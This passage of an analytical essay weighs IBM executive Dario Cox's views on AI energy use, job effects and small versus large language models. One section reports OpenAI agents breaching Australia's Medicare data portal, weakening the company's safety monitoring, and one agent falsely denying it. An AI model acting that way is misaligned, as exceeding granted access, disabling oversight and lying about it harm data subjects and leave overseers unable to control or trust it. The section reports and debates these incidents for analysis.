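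Total energy use is much larger than electricity use, because most cars, furnaces and boilers burn fuel. The IEA equates 13 exajoules with 3 percent of final energy consumption, which implies a total of roughly 120,000 TWh. For data centres to use all of that by 2040, their consumption would have to grow by about 44 percent every year. It grew by 17 percent in 2025, and 15 years at that rate would bring it to about 5,100 TWh, a little over 4 percent of the total. The SRC also counted phones, home computers and everything else with a processor, but Schorow's figure for all information and communications technology is only a little over 2 percent of global energy demand.

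The IEA's forecasts could be too high or too low. The agency reports that the energy needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year, but that video generation and agents can use hundreds or thousands of times as much as a simple text query. Cox's more modest warning about infrastructure is well supported. Data centres cluster in a few places and can be running in two or three years, while utilities usually take much longer to build a power line. By 2027 a server rack the size of a refrigerator may draw as much power at its peak as 65 households.

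The 2040 figure is still awkward for him because it comes from extending a trend many years ahead to a startling result. He objects to roughly the same reasoning when other people apply it to intelligence.

### The risk of moving too slowly

In July Cox told senators that "one of the biggest risks" was that industry would not deploy AI fast enough. By September he considered underuse perhaps the most consequential risk of all. The harm is the loss of benefits AI could have brought, as when a bank fails to catch fraud or a small firm cannot afford the research a large one buys. Rules can also cause this harm. Broadband Breakfast quotes him as saying that state-by-state regulation would probably impede innovation and keep some companies from experimenting. He still wants controls on deployment, and he told the House panel that responsible governance speeds adoption, presumably because firms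 are more willing to use AI they trust.

His evidence was IBM's experience with its own products, which the company says saved employees 3.9 million hours in 2024. IBM had about 270,000 employees, so that is about 14 hours each, less than two working days. The company also claimed productivity gains of about $3.5 billion over two years. Neither figure estimates what delay would cost the economy, and Cox did not say how much delay would be too much. A bank that waits a year can usually adopt the system later, but one that deploys a faulty system may have to reopen thousands of decisions. Warning about slow adoption also helps IBM's sales more directly than warning about any other risk he listed.

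Senator Jack Reed asked about the elimination of jobs. In a follow-up, Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester recalled Cox answering that lower-skilled workers would become more productive without losing their jobs, and she asked him for the research. Citizen Portal's AI-written summary, *Senate Subcommittee Urges Guardrails as AI Expands in Capital and Insurance Markets* (2025), adds that he expected tasks to change within occupations and called for adjustments to education and training.

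Later evidence gives him some support. Rinehart (2026) told senators in *The Evidence on Generative AI and the American Economy* that less experienced workers tend to gain most from the technology. In July 2026 the economist Liya Palagashvili testified that about 95 percent of firms using AI report no change in total employment, and that firms use it far more often to assist workers than to replace their tasks. But a firm that would have hired ten beginners without AI, and instead hired none, can truthfully report no change. The 95 percent is also a share of firms, so a few very large employers could cut many jobs with little effect on the figure.

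Cox's own forecast makes it harder to be reassuring about jobs. He expects each person to do ten times as much work. If that happens, employment will fall unless customers want about ten times as much work done. The backhoe he likes to cite made digging cheap, but it also reduced the number of people with shovels on each site.

### What agents did in 2026

By 16 October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). In June one of its agents breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of it until September, Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

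Four days after Fortune's count, OpenAI described two more cases, which ABC News covered in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026). Agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI thought this might be "benign" over-persistence but said it had no satisfying explanation.

AI systems that act outside their instructions are therefore no longer science fiction. But none of these cases comes close to supporting the much larger claim that AI could cause human extinction, or establishes that an agent had lasting goals of its own.

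Cox could reasonably reply that a program with too much access and a loosely worded task did something its owner did not want, and that engineers have decades of practice handling that problem by narrowing permissions, keeping logs and adding independent checks. The Medicare incident was a data breach, which belongs on his list of ordinary harms. Talk of a rogue mind could even reduce the blame on the company by drawing attention away from whoever gave the agent its access.

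Someone persuaded by Russell would answer that his argument requires only a system that pursues a task by means nobody approved and treats oversight as an obstacle, not a mind with a secret plan, and that OpenAI's agents did both while they were still weak enough for people to notice. The controls Cox would recommend include the kind of monitoring that two of these agents weakened. A false denial also doesn't fit well with the view of AI as ordinary software, which may fail to log an error but does not answer questions about it.

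If Cox is right, such failures should become rarer per hour of agents' work as developers improve their models, specifications and controls. If Russell's argument is right, some failures should persist in better models and become harder to detect. A list of 19 cases cannot settle this without knowing how many hours the agents worked and how many incidents nobody noticed.

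## Why does he favour smaller models suited to a purpose?

Cox can cite prices and measurements to support his view on the size of models, though he offered little evidence when he dismissed catastrophe. He starts from what companies use AI for, which is mostly routine work such as finding a clause in a contract, sorting complaints or telling an employee how much leave is left. He told Tech Brew that businesses "don't need an HR chatbot that knows how to do advanced physics" because it wastes energy and money. He accepted that giant models are valuable to people who need one system for both advanced mathematics and poetry, but argued that few companies do.

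### What each request costs

An LLM writes one token at a time, and in an ordinary ("dense") model each token takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter. A model with 70 billion parameters therefore needs about 140 billion operations per token, and one with 7 billion needs about 14 billion. Memory use shrinks in the same proportion. At two bytes per parameter, the larger model needs 140 gigabytes, or at least two of the 80-gigabyte processors common in data centres, while the smaller one needs 14 gigabytes and fits on a good graphics card. Belcak and colleagues (2025) at the chipmaker Nvidia estimate in *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* that serving a model with 70 to 175 billion parameters takes 10 to 30 times as much time, energy and computation as serving one with 7 billion.

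The saving from a small model depends on keeping its processor busy. Suppose a firm rents a processor for $3 an hour, or $72 a day, to run its own small model. Each request costs less than a tenth of a cent if the firm handles 100,000 a day, but 72 cents if it handles only 100. At the lower volume, the firm would probably do better to use a large model shared by thousands of customers. Belcak and colleagues concede that "the jury is still out" on this objection. The objection matters most for the small banks and start-ups that Cox hopes AI will help.

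Such a firm might still run its own model to protect its data. A bank that does so doesn't have to send a client's file to an outside vendor, which was one of the fears Cox described to the Senate. A large open-weight model would be just as private if it ran on the bank's own machines, but it would need far more hardware. Kate Soule, who manages the Granite products, told IBM's online magazine that a 3-billion-parameter Granite model can work with a very long document in four gigabytes of memory. A Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist's computer about the size of a bank card, can have that much memory.

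Speed is another advantage of smaller models, but Cox overstated it. In his July 2025 testimony, he said they can outperform larger ones where fraud checks must finish "in a matter of microseconds". To produce a single token, a processor has to read the whole model from memory. Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre chip, reads about 3.35 terabytes a second, so it takes about 4,000 microseconds to read a 7-billion-parameter model that occupies 14 gigabytes. That model would answer well before a 70-billion-parameter one, but a check that must finish in microseconds needs something far smaller than either, such as the statistical models banks already use to score payments.

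### An expert or the smartest person you know

Cox also argues that a small model can give better answers if it is trained mainly on one field. On Smart Talks with IBM in 2023, he described a model with 2.7 billion parameters that a Stanford group had trained only on biomedical literature. It answered questions about that literature better than some models with around 100 billion parameters. He compared using it to asking an expert for help rather than the smartest person you know.

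That example was already much weaker. In March 2023, Nori and colleagues reported in *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* that OpenAI's general-purpose model got about 80 percent on a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Stanford's model, which had beaten large general models of its own time, had scored about 50 percent on the same set. A company that trains its own specialised model also risks having it overtaken by a better general one.

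The scanned documents he mentioned to Tech Brew make a better case for small models. Bank technology chiefs kept telling him how much information they had locked up in old scans, so IBM trained a small model on layouts, fonts, charts and infographics, and largely left out natural photographs. The job is narrow, and a clerk can check whether the model has read an invoice number correctly. A general model may read the same page equally well, but it would cost the bank more for each of its millions of pages.

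Cox wants companies to adapt a general model of moderate size to a family of jobs and reuse it, rather than have a separate model for each task. This fits his testimony, in which he called LLMs a Swiss Army knife but also asked for "domain-specialized tools". When Goldstein compared older AI to waffle irons and toasters, and the new models to an oven that can cook anything, Cox called it a great analogy. He also acknowledged a drawback of specialisation in FastForward's *IBM sees an AI future with smaller, more focused models* (2025), saying that going very deep on one capability often harms others.

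### Ten times smaller a year later

By May 2026 he had a stronger argument. He told IBM Research that language models are becoming more "capability dense", meaning that they can do more per parameter. He said a developer can match a big model a year later with one a tenth of its size, as 7-billion-parameter models now match earlier 70-billion ones. At some point, he argued, it becomes "foolish to play in the upper end of the scale game", because winning is expensive and "your lead is ephemeral".

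Tenfold growth in a year means that density doubles every

12 ÷ log₂(10) ≈ 12 ÷ 3.32 ≈ 3.6 months.

This is almost exactly the published estimate. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, defined density as a ratio:

capability density = parameters a reference model would need for the same score ÷ parameters the model actually has.

To find the top number, they trained six small reference models, the largest with 0.8 billion parameters, and measured how prediction error on test answers fell as the models grew. They used further models to connect that error with test scores. They could then use any model's score to work out how large a reference model would need to be to match it. For example, a 4-billion-parameter model with a density of 3 scores as well as a reference model with 12 billion parameters.

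Xiao and colleagues applied this to 29 open models and five benchmarks covering general knowledge, logic, mathematics and programming. The highest density on record doubled about every 3.3 months. A later version with 51 models put the doubling time at 3.5 months for February 2023 to April 2025, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law", revealing inherent trends in efficient development*. At that rate, density increases about 10.8-fold a year.

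The result depends on how reliable the benchmarks are. If test questions leak into a model's training text, its score rises and it looks denser than it is, a problem Xiao and colleagues acknowledged and left for later work. The trend line also follows the densest models of each period, so a typical model lags behind it. Half of the paper's ten authors worked at ModelBest, which develops the small MiniCPM models, and one MiniCPM model was among the densest in the study. The trend has held since 2023, which is a reason to expect it to continue next year but a poor basis for planning a decade ahead.

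Small models also cost more to make than to run, and someone has to pay for the training before a bank can download the result. Xiao and colleagues credit much of the gain to more and cleaner training data. Meta trained its first Llama model on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion. They also found that shrinking a finished large model usually made it less dense.

### Facts do not shrink as skills do

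Li (2026) argues in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* that the trend covers only part of what a model can do. A better training method can teach a smaller model the rules of arithmetic, but the model still has to store facts it cannot work out, such as the year an obscure museum opened. Li cites an estimate that a model can store about two bits of factual knowledge per parameter. At that rate, a model with 7 billion parameters can hold at most 1.75 gigabytes of facts, and one with 70 billion can hold ten times as much.

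To test this, Li wrote 1,400 questions on facts ranging from famous to very obscure and asked models of known size to answer them. If the density of facts in models had grown at the rate Xiao and colleagues found, scores at a given size should have risen by about 1.3 percentage points a month. Across 100 open-weight models, they rose by 0.13 points a month, too little to distinguish from no change.

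Li also used the test to estimate the unpublished sizes of commercial models. Benjamin and Lawrence, in *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, found an undisclosed scoring rule and 131 ambiguous or wrong questions. Correcting for these cut the estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion, with wide error bars. But the flat trend in factual recall held up in every check they ran. They add that Xiao and colleagues never meant their law to cover recall, so both results can be true.

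Cox's tenfold figure is therefore a claim about skills such as reasoning and coding, and a 7-billion-parameter model will still store less factual knowledge than last year's 70-billion one. This hardly matters for many of his examples, such as the personnel chatbot he described in 2023, which looks up the company's leave policy. The gap matters more when nobody knows in advance which document to supply, as when a contract depends on an unfamiliar point of foreign law and the model has to detect the problem.

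### Foolish for whom?

Cox was talking about companies that build the largest models, and his warning applies less well to those that rent them. A developer may spend a fortune on a lead that lasts a year, but a customer who pays by the token can use the large model for that year and switch when a smaller one catches up. Whether the customer should do so depends on the task. A year's head start may be worth far more than it costs if the customer needs to find a flaw in software before an attacker does, but it is worth nothing for sorting complaints.

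The "pack of smaller models" behind the leader also depends on the leader to some extent. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, a family that Belcak and colleagues praise, was trained to reason on samples that the much larger DeepSeek-R1 generated. If every developer took Cox's advice and stopped building the largest models, there would be fewer large models to generate training data for small ones, and density would probably grow more slowly.

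### Granite

IBM's own models show how Cox's teams apply these ideas.

| Release | Sizes of the main language models | Design |
|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.0, October 2025 | 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters | Mostly a hybrid of two architectures |
| Granite 4.1, April 2026 | 3, 8 and 30 billion | Dense |
| Granite 4.2, August 2026 | 3, 8 and 30 billion | Dense, with step-by-step reasoning |

Granite 4.0 combines two designs to address a weakness of the transformer, the standard design for LLMs. A transformer compares each token with all the earlier ones, so a text twice as long takes about four times as many calculations. Mamba-2, a newer design, processes text in order and keeps a running summary of fixed size, so a text twice as long takes only twice as many. Transformers remain better at learning from examples in a prompt, so IBM combined the two, with nine Mamba-2 layers for each transformer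 layer, as Soule and Bergmann explain in *IBM Granite 4.0*. They claim that the hybrid needs over 70 percent less memory than conventional models for long inputs and many simultaneous sessions. This is IBM's own figure, and it does not apply to short questions from one user, where the parameters take up most of the memory.

The 7- and 32-billion-parameter models were also mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The 32-billion model uses 9 billion at a time, so it needs as much memory as any 32-billion model but only about as much computation as a 9-billion one. "Small" can therefore refer to either memory or computation.

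The best outside evidence for Granite 4.0 comes from Stanford's HELM project, which tests models on common benchmarks. Soule and Bergmann report that on IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, the 32-billion-parameter model beat every open-weight model except Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 402 billion. This supports Cox's case for the kind of work he has in mind. But a model can pass IFEval by keeping to a word limit or a format, so the result is weak evidence of how well it handles harder reasoning.

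Seven months later, IBM found that its new 8-billion-parameter model matched or beat the old 32-billion one on tests IBM had chosen, according to IBM Research's *Introducing the IBM Granite 4.1 family of models*. That is a halving in size about every three and a half months, as Cox would predict. But the new model needs only slightly less computation, because it uses all 8 billion of its parameters for each token, while the old one used only 9 billion. The memory needed for the parameters fell fourfold, from about 64 gigabytes to 16.

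Granite 4.2 also makes it harder to calculate how much a small model saves. Cox had told Tech Brew that customers did not want a model that spends 50 seconds on every question, and in April IBM was promoting Granite 4.1 for its ability to answer without long reasoning. By August the company had built reasoning into the whole family because agents need to plan and check their steps, as IBM Research explains in *Granite 4.2 brings native reasoning to enterprise agents*. Reasoning uses more tokens, and a 7-billion-parameter model that writes 2,000 tokens does about as much computation as a 70-billion-parameter model that answers in 200. The small model still needs less memory, but a buyer should compare the cost per finished job rather than per token.

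### Who uses small models?

Companies have come to favour cheap models they can control. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (November 2026) covers a report by the Republican chairs of two House committees. The report found that American firms, including Airbnb and DoorDash, are adopting Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, easy to customise and work well. The chairs consider this a security risk. The firms' reasons are almost word for word Cox's, but they are reasons for using open models, which are not always small. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, for example, has 1.6 trillion parameters.

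*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, December 2025) seems to count against him. The study analysed 100 trillion tokens of traffic through OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many different models. Models with fewer than 15 billion parameters lost share, while usage of those with 15 to 70 billion surged, according to *The Misunderstood Small Model Market*, a Mozilla.ai blog article that questions the finding. A company that runs an 8-billion-parameter model on its own machines sends nothing to OpenRouter, so the study doesn't capture the private use that Cox recommends. The growing middle band also includes Granite's 30-billion-parameter model, which Cox would call small. The study is therefore better evidence against the very smallest models than against his general view.

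The stronger evidence against him comes from difficult work. Frontier models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Success at long tasks depends heavily on small differences in reliability. An agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time completes a 50-step job without an error about 60 percent of the time. At 95 percent per step, it does so about 8 percent of the time. Real agents can catch some of their mistakes, but a slightly more reliable model may still be the only one worth using.

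Leads at the frontier are as short as Cox says. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, after its release on 9 November 2026. Eight days later, Epoch AI reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it, though Astra is also a frontier model rather than a small one.

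### Using both

IBM uses large models as well as small ones. In October 2025, within a week of releasing Granite 4.0, it announced an agreement with Anthropic to build Claude into IBM's software, starting with a tool for programmers. In a video that IBM sponsored, Soule told RedMonk (2025) that IBM pairs small models with much larger ones from Anthropic, Mistral and others. She told IBM's magazine that some complex reasoning would always "need much bigger models".

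Krishna, IBM's chief executive, takes a similar position with more salesmanship. At the company's Think conference in May 2025, he called massive general-purpose models "very useful" but said companies would need much smaller ones, with perhaps 3 to 20 billion parameters, to get value from their own data. ITPro's *There is no law of computer science* (2025) also quotes him as saying that smaller models "are now more accurate than larger models". That can be true of a particular task, but as a general statement it contradicts Soule.

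In 2023 Cox advised picking the right size of model for the problem, which leaves room for a large one. Belcak and colleagues recommend the same division for agents, with small models by default and large ones for the steps that need them. Suppose a large model costs 20 times as much per request as a small one, and a company sends it one request in ten. For every ten requests, the company pays 9 units for the small model and 20 for the large one. The total of 29 is about 85 percent less than the 200 it would have paid using only the large model. Yet more than two-thirds of what it still spends goes to the maker of the large model, so selling large models can pay well even if small models handle most requests.

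The company also has to recognise hard requests before a small model gets them wrong. A program can check each answer and send the request to a larger model if the answer fails, but IBM's checking adapter misjudges about one case in six. How much that matters depends on the job. An employee who gets a wrong answer about leave will probably ask again. But if a bank wrongly refuses a customer a loan, the customer may never learn that a larger model would have read the application correctly.
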